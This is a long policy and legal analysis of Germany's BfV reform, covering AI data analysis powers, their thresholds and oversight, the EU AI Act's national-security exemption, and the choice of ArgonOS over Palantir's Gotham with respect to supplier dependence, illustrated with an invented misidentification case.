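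The draft put few limits on methods either. According to Görlitz, the BfV could have created profiles of individuals and used software to make complex assessments of people and situations. The Constitutional Court considers these uses among the most intrusive.

### How low the threshold was

The draft graded threats by how urgently the BfV needed to observe them. As Görlitz reads it, the agency could run far-reaching analyses once a threat was in "considerable" need of observation. She wanted the draft to require the higher grade, "particularly considerable", for such analyses.

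A group reached the lower grade if facts suggested that it was capable of harming the constitutional order or another interest the BfV protects. If its members committed crimes to pursue its aims, even minor ones, the draft treated this capability as proven. Görlitz writes that putting up stickers or tearing down posters could be enough. The group would still have to count as a threat first, for example because it works against the constitutional order, so not every sticker campaign would be open to analysis. But the agency would no longer have to ask whether a small group with hostile aims could achieve anything. The Constitutional Court objected to such automatic presumptions in Hesse's intelligence law in 2024, so the clause was one of the legally weakest in the draft.

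A group could also reach the lower grade by systematically hiding its activities. This criterion makes sense for a terrorist cell, but activists and journalists also encrypt their messages, often because someone is threatening them.

The higher grade, which Görlitz prefers as the threshold, did not cover groups that pursue their aims only by legal means, so the BfV could not have run far-reaching analyses on them. This would have limited the agency's work, because much of its job is to observe movements early, and a movement can be hostile to the constitution for years before any member breaks the law. The BfV could still have read such groups' publications and searched its own files for known names.

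The invented case of the arson tip shows how far the draft departed from the police standard. Suppose the people at the 2023 meeting belonged to an extremist group under observation, and one member had illegally put up stickers for it. The group would then automatically meet the lower grade. Once the BfV had obtained Jana Keller's telephone records under a separate power, it could run the broad analysis that produces the network of twelve people. Police with the same tip would first need facts suggesting that an attack was likely in the foreseeable future. If Keller was planning the attack, the BfV might find her accomplice before she bought any fuel. If the old report meant Jonas Keller, the agency would have confused two people with the same surname and linked ten bystanders to an extremist plot.

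The July draft let the BfV use intelligence methods against third parties "connected" with a threat if there was reason to expect useful information. Görlitz objects that the court requires more than a loose connection. Analysis software makes this problem worse because it produces many connections, and an analyst could use the graph itself as the reason to watch the physiotherapist.

The draft also allowed the BfV to pass personal data to trade supervisors without evidence of an identifiable danger, and to inform private bodies for a long list of purposes, including protecting companies and the educational aims of schools and nurseries. A nursery worker whom the software had linked to the wrong group might lose her job without the police being involved.

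### AI, automated orders and training

Section 37 expressly allowed the BfV to use AI. It required the agency to avoid discriminatory results and maintain security standards but, according to Görlitz, did not specify how. A third condition concerned where suppliers were based.

The BfV also had to spot-check whether the software was "functioning properly". Görlitz considers this too vague for complex AI. A program can run without a fault and still report a meeting that never took place, or rate one group of people as more suspicious because the agency's files contain more about them. She wants checks for these errors and for misuse by the agency's staff.

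At the October hearing, Markus Löffelmann called the bill's lack of a procedure for handling false results from AI systems a massive regulatory defect. Such a procedure would matter most after the BfV has passed a finding on. If an analyst then discovers that the report meant Jonas Keller, someone has to trace every authority and employer that received the wrong name.

The draft's most far-reaching clause allowed the software to order "protective measures" without a human decision. The ministry had cyberattacks in mind, and argued that involving a human would add no relevant quality control and would delay the defence too long. This is persuasive for blocking hostile data that could disable a hospital within seconds, but much less so for deleting files or disabling a server, because attackers often work through computers that belong to someone else. Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior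 official at the Federal Justice Ministry, called it irresponsible to let an autonomous system decide who is behind an attack. Görlitz wants a complete ban on orders without human involvement.

The BfV reportedly intends to use ArgonOS with people doing the analysis, so none of this describes its planned use. But the law would also apply to later versions of the program and to any replacement.

The draft was less open about AI training. Section 36 contained a general power to reuse data for new purposes, and only the explanatory notes made clear that this included training AI on the agency's files. Görlitz says the text does not exclude data on bystanders or distinguish data by how intrusively the BfV collected them. It also does not limit which products or models the agency may train. A model can retain information from a file after the agency has deleted it, so data from an entry that the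 law requires the BfV to erase could still influence how the software assesses other people.

### The case for the power and the case against it

The government says Germany faces constant espionage, sabotage and terrorism, much of it directed by Russia, and that its services lack powers their partners have. According to beck-aktuell, several attacks in recent years failed only because foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip. The government wants to end this dependence.

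That is a serious argument for stronger intelligence services, but it supports some parts of the reform better than others. Foreign tips often come from intercepted communications, which the BfV cannot replace by linking files it already has. An analysis platform would help more if the agency already had the decisive information but had not noticed it. This may well happen, but the government has published no examples.

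Luca Manns, who heads a research centre on intelligence services at the University of Cologne, told the hearing that AI could protect fundamental rights by filtering out large amounts of irrelevant material. The 2023 police ruling supports his argument where the software discards a bystander's record at once, but the software can also keep the record and add it to a graph. His argument would be stronger if the law required the software to discard irrelevant records.

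Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, criticise the AI powers in both halves of the reform. They say the bill treats a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" that excuses it from established requirements for responsible state decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the law restrains the BND and the BfV differently, when the BfV deserves stricter control. There is good reason to agree with them about the BfV, because it works inside Germany, where its findings can affect someone's job, gun licence or political activity.

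The data protection commissioner was concerned about the reform because the tasks of the police, the military and the intelligence services increasingly overlap. Several authorities could each monitor the same person within their own limits but together intrude more than the constitution allows. Data analysis increases this risk if the authorities also pool their findings. The July draft allowed the BfV to analyse data jointly with other German authorities, including by automated means.

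Clara Bünger of the Left party told the Bundestag that the coalition was building a "turnkey surveillance state" for the AfD, according to taz. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens called such statements fundamental opposition, though he also rejected the BfV law. cash.ch's *Mehr Macht und mehr Kontrolle für die Geheimdienste* explains that the new law lets the BfV restrict cooperation with a state intelligence service if vital security interests are at risk. The rule responds to fears that secrets could leak if an extremist party joins a state government. The rule would not help if such a party ran the Federal Interior Ministry, which supervises the BfV.

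By the court's standards, the July version of section 37 was probably constitutional for simple searches but unconstitutional for AI profiling. Intelligence services may start investigating earlier than the police, but section 37 used most of that leeway by combining a low threshold with unlimited data and AI. The reform also weakened the reason for the leeway by giving the BfV powers to intervene, though limits on those powers reduce this effect. The government says the new measures remain covert and involve no force against people, and Marc Henrichmann stressed that the BfV may intervene only when the police cannot.

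The AfD, the Left and the Greens predict that the BfV's new powers to intervene will fail in the Constitutional Court. A challenge to the analysis power could take a long time. The court ruled on Hesse's police law almost five years after the state parliament passed it. The BfV could therefore use the analysis power for years even if the court eventually rejects it.

### Oversight moves to the Control Council

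The G 10 Commission has approved the BfV's interceptions, the data protection commissioner has checked its handling of personal data, and the parliamentary panel has supervised its work in general. The reform abolishes the G 10 Commission and gives its tasks to the Independent Control Council, which until now reviewed only the BND's surveillance. The Council also takes over data protection oversight from the commissioner, according to the Bundestag. The July draft left the commissioner only areas such as the BfV's general administration and staff training.

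The government wants to end the fragmentation of oversight. This would help with overseeing data analysis, because one body could follow the same information from the approval of a phone tap to its appearance in a graph two years later. Jan-Hendrik Dietrich told the hearing that the reform removed duplicate structures and made oversight more professional. In 2024 the Constitutional Court required full-time oversight and found the G 10 Commission insufficient. The ruling explains why the commission had to lose its oversight role, but not why the data protection commissioner did too.

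Görlitz regards the commissioner's removal as a serious loss. The commissioner's staff have years of experience in examining databases and software, while the Council consists largely of former judges. The July draft added two members who did not have to be judges but had to be fully qualified lawyers. It did not change the part of the Council that carries out administrative checks. Finding a back door or a discriminatory scoring model requires testing the program, preferably with access to its code.

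The government's bill later provided for an increase in the Council's membership from six to nine, and the adopted law raises it to twelve, according to taz. This partly addresses the objection that the Council would have too few people, but it addresses the objection about expertise only if the Council also hires technical staff.

Under the July draft, the Council had to review the BfV's data analyses every two years. Görlitz thinks this is too infrequent for a new tool, and notes that the draft did not define the review's scope. The BfV's president, Sinan Selen, said in October that it would be possible to judge within two years whether the reform had succeeded. The Council might have examined the software once by then under the draft's timetable.

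Particularly intrusive measures need the Council's approval in advance. In urgent cases the services may begin at once, but must submit the order without delay and stop if the Council does not confirm it, Berliner Zeitung reports. Löffelmann and the constitutional lawyer Matthias Bäcker told the hearing that the bill required prior approval for too few measures. For data analysis, Görlitz describes only the periodic review and the agency's own spot checks. If the adopted version is the same, nobody outside the BfV has to approve a profile before an analyst creates it.

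People who think the agency has mishandled their data would also have to complain to the Council, which has worked in strict secrecy and has no experience handling complaints. The July draft gave complainants no procedural rights and excluded all activities of the intelligence services from freedom of information requests. The airport worker with a false link in her file would have to suspect that the link existed before she could ask the Council to look for it.

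Dobrindt told the Bundestag that the reform introduced the strongest controls Germany had ever had, according to Deutschlandfunk. The larger Council gives his claim some support. But the Council's task has also grown, since it now has to oversee two services with new powers and AI systems, and its size does not show how often anyone will inspect the software.

### Why the EU's AI Act offers little help

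The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains many of the technical rules that critics say the German law lacks. It classes certain police uses of AI as high-risk, including some profiling of people during investigations. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

These rules do not bind the BfV when it works on national security. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether a public authority or a private company does the work. The details of the German law therefore matter more than they would for a police force. If that law only requires the BfV to avoid discriminatory results, no European rule specifies how the agency must test for them.

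According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, a provider that sells a system for both exempt and ordinary purposes must still comply with the Act, although an intelligence service remains free to use the system for national security. ChapsVision also offers ArgonOS to customers such as banks, so the BfV might benefit from tests and documentation that ChapsVision had to produce for them. The BfV would not get this benefit from a version built only for intelligence services.

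Joint analysis with the police is harder to classify. The recitals also state that a national security system comes under the Act if someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. If BfV analysts and police investigators worked on the same graph, the BfV's exemption would not cover the police's work. The two authorities would have to separate their uses or apply the stricter rules to the shared system.

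## Whether a French supplier makes the BfV less dependent

The BfV would be less exposed to the US government with ArgonOS than with Palantir's Gotham. It would still depend heavily on its supplier. No outsider has seen the contract that determines how heavily.

Many politicians who welcomed the purchase largely equated having a European supplier with independence. Sebastian Fiedler of the Social Democrats told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that Germany needs European alternatives, and that this independence has long been part of its national security strategy. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens said that a state that wants to act with sovereignty must not use Palantir. Palantir disagrees, according to *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. The company says sovereignty should depend on who controls the data, the decisions and the mission, and not merely on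 the supplier's nationality.

That test is sensible, though Palantir has an obvious reason to propose it. The table applies the test to six things that could go wrong.

| Risk | Gotham | ArgonOS | Effect of a French owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government orders the supplier to hand over data | US orders could reach data that Palantir holds | French orders could reach data that ChapsVision holds, and US orders might | Lowers the American risk and adds a French one |
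| The supplier or its government stops updates | Washington could press Palantir | Paris could press ChapsVision | Lowers the risk |
| The supplier's staff see or alter data | Palantir's engineers work inside German police offices | rola may do much of this work | Depends on the contract |
| The agency cannot leave | High risk after years of use | High risk after years of use | None |
| Nobody independent can inspect the source code | Possible if Palantir agrees | ChapsVision says its code is open | Depends on the contract |
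| The supplier is sold or moves abroad | Already American | Could pass to a non-European owner | Adds a risk that the contract could limit |

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The American law that comes up most often in this debate is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. The Act applies to companies that provide electronic communication services, or that store or process data remotely for the public. They must disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if the servers are abroad. Investigators still need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, depending on the data.

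An order can therefore succeed only if American courts have jurisdiction over the company, the company provides a service of this kind, and it holds or controls the data. If the BfV ran Gotham on its own servers with no outside connection, Palantir would not hold the agency's files and could not hand them over. That would change if Palantir hosted the system, kept backups or could log in for maintenance. Even an error report could contain real names, and an American court could demand the report once the company received it.

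ChapsVision may be exposed to the CLOUD Act, although Dr. Web's *BfV wählt ArgonOS statt Palantir* states that it builds its software without any such exposure. The Act applies regardless of who owns a company. A foreign firm that does enough business in the United States can come under American jurisdiction, and about a fifth of ChapsVision's customers are there. The BfV's best protection against an order under the Act is a local installation, which it reportedly has. A local installation of Palantir's Gotham would protect its data in the same way.

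A French owner still helps if the supplier holds some data, for instance to repair a fault, because the US government could put pressure on Palantir's headquarters but ChapsVision has no American parent company. However, ChapsVision must obey French law, and it also works for the DGSI, whose interests will not always match the BfV's. EU law would offer limited protection against an order from a French intelligence service, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. There is no public sign that France has tried to obtain data this way.

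The CLOUD Act also covers only part of what critics fear, since it concerns criminal investigations. Manuel Atug of AG KRITIS, a group of specialists in critical infrastructure, worries about spying. He says in Kontext:Wochenzeitung's *Palantir in Baden-Württemberg* that Palantir would extract data if American intelligence services told it to. That would require a different legal power or quiet cooperation. Disconnecting the server would do little to stop someone inside the building from copying files.

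### Engineers and updates

According to Atug, Palantir's technicians are at the state criminal police offices from Monday to Friday, seven of them in Bavaria and two to four in Hesse. They maintain the software and build its data pipelines, the connections that feed each police database into the platform. Someone who controls a pipeline can see the data passing through it and change the result. In the invented arson case, an engineer could loosen the rule for matching initials, and the software would then merge Jana Keller with Jonas Keller even though nobody had edited either record.

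Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry rejects this. It says Palantir's staff help only occasionally, under police supervision and without access to operational data, and that running the system in its own data centres prevents any data from leaving. The ministry did not explain how the police supervise the staff. Using its own data centres addresses the fear of a leak over the internet, but Atug is worried about people who sit at the machines. The Bundeswehr's reasons for avoiding Palantir show that it shares his concern.

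No one has confirmed that rola works on the BfV's system. If rola does connect the BfV's databases to ArgonOS, a German company's employees would do the most sensitive work, and German authorities could vet them and prosecute them for a leak. This would be a considerable improvement, but it would come from rola's role rather than from ChapsVision's nationality. French engineers who came to Berlin every week would have much the same access as Palantir's.

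The engineers also matter because software needs maintenance. If the supplier stopped updating a program on the BfV's own servers, the program would keep running unless its licence needed regular renewal. But security holes would stay open, and a connector could fail as soon as another authority changed its database. Kontext:Wochenzeitung's *Grüne Urabstimmung* quotes a Handelsblatt interview with Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, about this dependence. Karp said that if a new party came to power and wanted to misuse the software, Palantir could not rip it out, but it would not work in the long run without the company's engineers and maintenance.

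Karp meant to reassure people, but his remark also shows how much power Palantir has over its customers, which weakens the company's argument that control matters more than nationality. The American government could try to use that power through export controls or political pressure. The cut-off it imposed on Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 gives the BfV good reason to plan for this.

The US government has far less power over ChapsVision than over Palantir. If the BfV uses an American language model with ArgonOS, Washington might block new versions, but a model already installed would keep running. The French government could also put pressure on ChapsVision, and France elects a new president in spring 2027. Germany would have better legal remedies against France than against the United States because it could rely on the EU's rules on free trade between member states, though these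 contain exceptions for security. An abrupt French cut-off seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine slow repairs during a political dispute, and Germany would find it harder to prove that these delays were deliberate.

### Leaving, inspecting and changing owners

Esposito and Egbert distinguish dependence on a supplier, on its technology and on the structures that develop around it. A French supplier might be easier to deal with, but the BfV would depend just as much on the technology and the structures. The best evidence of how hard it can be to leave is that the DGSI has used a supposedly temporary tool for ten years.

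Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff add that a platform can remove bureaucratic friction that serves as a check on the state. For example, an analyst who once had to request an old file from another department and explain why might find it in her ArgonOS search results. This saves time, but it also removes a colleague's chance to refuse. Once the agency has reorganised its work around such searches, its staff will probably resist any replacement, from any country, that restores the delay.

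A supplier's nationality does not determine whether a customer can inspect its source code. Bavaria had the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examine the code of its Palantir system, and in 2023 the state announced that the institute had found no back doors. ChapsVision promises openness, but the BfV would need a contractual right to see all of the code, including later versions. It is not known whether the BfV has this right.

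A change of owner is the only risk that is clearly greater with ChapsVision than with Palantir. Selling Palantir would probably not change which government has power over it. If an American company bought ChapsVision, for instance after its planned stock market listing, the BfV would have the dependence it had tried to avoid. France can block foreign takeovers in sensitive industries and would have a strong motive to protect a supplier of the DGSI. Germany could object to a sale, but the French government would make the decision.

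### The clause on European suppliers

To protect digital sovereignty, section 37(7) no. 1 of the July draft of the new BfV law favoured European suppliers of analysis software. The draft's parallel rule for the foreign intelligence service, the BND, allowed it to buy from a company or public body outside the EU only if no offer from within the EU was equally suitable and the BND could not develop the software itself.

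Peter Schantz, who reviewed the BND rule for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), welcomes the aim but notes that the rule does not exclude software from third countries. It also sets no requirements for checking such software or its supplier. The term "equally suitable" gives the agency considerable discretion, because the agency itself decides what it needs. If it asked for ten years of experience in large police and intelligence systems, for example, few companies apart from Palantir would qualify.

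Görlitz considers the BfV rule unsuitable for protecting sovereignty. She asks whether a foreign company could get round it through a European branch or subsidiary. Palantir already has a German head office, according to taz's *Überwachungssoftware Palantir*. If the rule covered only the seat of the company signing the contract, that office might be enough for Palantir to qualify. Schantz explains that this would defeat the rule's purpose because foreign authorities could order the parent company to disclose the German agency's data.

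Görlitz also points out that the rule did not cover a European supplier that later moved to a third country. A one-time check of the company's address would miss such a move. She says the legislature must consider the discriminatory effect of preferring Europeans, which could matter if an excluded company challenged a purchase.

Görlitz mainly objects that the draft law set requirements for the supplier but hardly any for the software. A European company can also suffer a data leak, manipulate results or sell a program that reaches its results in ways nobody can follow. It learns about the agency's work and could, in the worst case, obstruct that work. Görlitz therefore wants the law to require checks of the source code, or of how the software works and how secure it is, before an agency starts using it and again with each update.

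These objections are convincing, and the rule could not have replaced technical checks, but it could still have done some good. It would have made agencies look for European products before buying American ones, and new suppliers need customers in order to improve their software.

It is unclear whether the rule survived, because the Bundestag amended the reform before adopting it, and the summary published with the roll call in its *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2026) does not mention suppliers. Some section numbers have changed since July. The BfV's powers to intervene started at section 60 in the draft, but *NACHRICHTENDIENST-REFORM* (2026), from the small news site PresseCop24, puts them in section 59 of the new law. It also reports that the Bundesrat has until 18 December to act and that the law is due to take effect on 31 December. If the BfV bought ArgonOS in the spring, the rule would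 mainly affect its next purchase.

### Performance and origin

Marc Henrichmann, the Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary oversight panel, considers the software's performance more important than its origin. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *NRW-Polizeisoftware*, a comment on the choice facing North Rhine-Westphalia's police, calls for testing speed, the quality of the hits, susceptibility to error and ease of use. It also counts data protection and the ability to control the system as part of performance.

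Performance is a better basis for a purchase than a European address, but the two are harder to separate than Henrichmann's ranking suggests. If one platform finds slightly more links in a test but its supplier's government might cut off support during a crisis, the other may well perform better over ten years. The agency should therefore count reliability of supply, which depends partly on the supplier's country, as a feature.

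Karp's claim that Germany cannot do without Palantir goes much further. He told Bild that the German debate about AI software sounded like talk of witchcraft, DW reported. Some of his German customers partly agree. Metzger's *US-Analysesoftware für deutsche Polizei* reports that Hesse's interior minister, Roman Poseck, said there would be a considerable security gap without the software. Kontext:Wochenzeitung's *Palantir bei EnBW und Polizei* reports that his colleague in Baden-Württemberg, Manuel Hagel, said in July that a market-ready alternative was still some way off and that the police could not wait. Hagel also said he did not want to renew the contract.

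As far as is known, twelve of Germany's sixteen states have no police contract with Palantir. If the software were indispensable, these states should be noticeably worse at preventing or solving serious crimes, but neither Karp nor the ministers have shown that they are. Even in Baden-Württemberg, the police were not yet using Gotham when Hagel said they could not wait.

That state's interior ministry justified its purchase with two knife attacks in 2024, in Mannheim and Solingen. Kontext:Wochenzeitung points out that neither attacker had come to police attention before. A program that searches police files could not have identified them in advance. The BfV, as an intelligence service, has other sources and might have had information on them, but that would be an argument for linking data, not for Gotham in particular.

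Karp's claim is more plausible for a force that already uses Palantir's software, because removing it next month would leave at least a temporary gap. The BfV has no known Palantir system. North Rhine-Westphalia will provide the first good German evidence on replacing Palantir's software. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Polizeisoftware in NRW* says that success could make the state a model for others, while failure would strengthen those who have always thought Palantir irreplaceable. It also warns that trusting only the existing supplier would make the dependence permanent.

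Support for Palantir within the government seems to have become rare. Von Notz told taz that most state interior ministers and at least three federal ministers (justice, defence and digital affairs) reject the software. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, has called for less dependence on individual IT companies. The federal government nevertheless told von Notz that each ministry decides on purchases according to its needs, and that the government did not have to take a general position. Many of these critics have political reasons for avoiding Palantir, so their number is weak evidence about whether ArgonOS works.

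### What changes for people in the data

Görlitz welcomed the reported decision against Palantir but, like Clara Bünger of the Left party, thinks the analysis itself is a danger to rights, whoever supplies the software. Görlitz told DW that people might avoid a protest or break off contact with someone for fear of ending up in a database.

The netzpolitik.org comment *Totalitäre Tendenzen* goes further and calls big data analysis totalitarian because it is meant to link everything with everything. It also mocks politicians who want Palantir-style software as long as it is European. The charge of totalitarianism is too sweeping, because a search for one phone number in a few files has little in common with a profile of someone's whole life, and the Constitutional Court treats them very differently. But the comment is right that such a profile is just as intrusive when the software is European.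 In the invented arson case, ArgonOS would add Keller's physiotherapist to the network just as Gotham would.

The choice of supplier matters to some people if data leak. Someone who fled political persecution might be in danger if the wrong government obtained their file, and an activist might be refused entry to the United States. Keeping data away from foreign authorities protects these people, but it does not help someone who loses a job in Germany because the BfV's software linked them to the wrong group.

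Bünger also warned that what people now sell as digital sovereignty could become a tool of authoritarian forces. If Palantir could halt a German system by withdrawing its engineers, as Karp's remark about maintenance suggests, it could in theory stop a future government from misusing it. A state that could run the software by itself would not face that outside check. Still, a foreign company could not be relied on to protect German rights, because it might side with the government that pays it, and it could just as easily withdraw its engineers from a lawful one. Protection has to come from legal limits and from people who can enforce them.

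Kelber describes two shifts of power, from citizens to the state and from the democratically controlled state to private companies. Buying from a company under European law may reduce the second shift a little, and software that the state controls itself would reduce it much more, but neither would return any power to citizens. A more independent BfV could even gain more power over them, so sovereignty and civil rights need separate safeguards.

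### Code access, exit terms and public software

The code checks that Görlitz wants would help most against back doors and security flaws. The BfV would also need to build the program it runs from the code it had examined, since a supplier could otherwise show one version and install another. Reading code is less useful for measuring how often a language model invents a meeting or treats two people as one. Technicians could test for these errors by putting records with known answers into a test system and counting the mistakes after every update.

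Someone outside the agency should see the test results. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, argues that the executive's accountability to parliament requires enough knowledge of what happens inside the government, including the software it uses. A minister who cannot explain how a program reached a false result cannot really take responsibility for it. The government could give the results to the oversight panel and the Independent Control Council in secret without revealing anything to foreign services.

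Open formats would make it easier for the BfV to change suppliers. The agency should be able to export its original records, the links between them and the reasons for each link in a form that another program can read. As a rough illustration, suppose 500 analysts each confirm ten matches a day on 200 days a year, or a million matches annually. If a new system could not read these and staff needed two minutes to redo each one, a single year's matches would take over 33,000 hours, or about 21 years of work for one person. After five years, the agency would probably stay with its supplier or let the new software redo the matches without analysts confirming them.

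Exit terms could deal with several of the other risks. The contract could oblige ChapsVision to help with a move to another system and let the BfV keep using ArgonOS until the replacement works. It could also let the agency cancel if a non-European buyer takes over the company. ChapsVision could deposit its current source code with a trustee, who would release it if the company collapsed or stopped providing updates. To make much use of the code, the BfV would have to train its own technicians or pay another company to learn the system. The agency was in the best position to ask for these terms before it signed. If it did not, it can ask when it wants to extend the licence.

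Publicly funded open-source software would come closest to the open systems Kelber wants. Any qualified company could maintain it, and the BfV could keep using it even if that company were sold. Publishing the code would not require publishing the BfV's data. Hostile intelligence services could search the code for flaws, though, so the state would have to pay people to find and fix them first.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. A development team the size of ChapsVision's, which has 450 people, would cost €45 million a year at an assumed €100,000 per person, or around 8 per cent of the BfV's 2025 budget. The BfV would not need everything ChapsVision makes, and it could share the expense with the BND and the federal police. But building a full platform would take years, and public IT projects often run late.

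A more realistic start would be for the state to own the data schema and pipelines and buy the search and graph functions from a company. It could then change the analysis software without reconnecting every database, and its own staff would decide which data flow where. If rola, a company in Oberhausen, builds the schema and pipelines for the BfV, the contract should give the agency ownership of them, because otherwise it could become unable to switch to another supplier.
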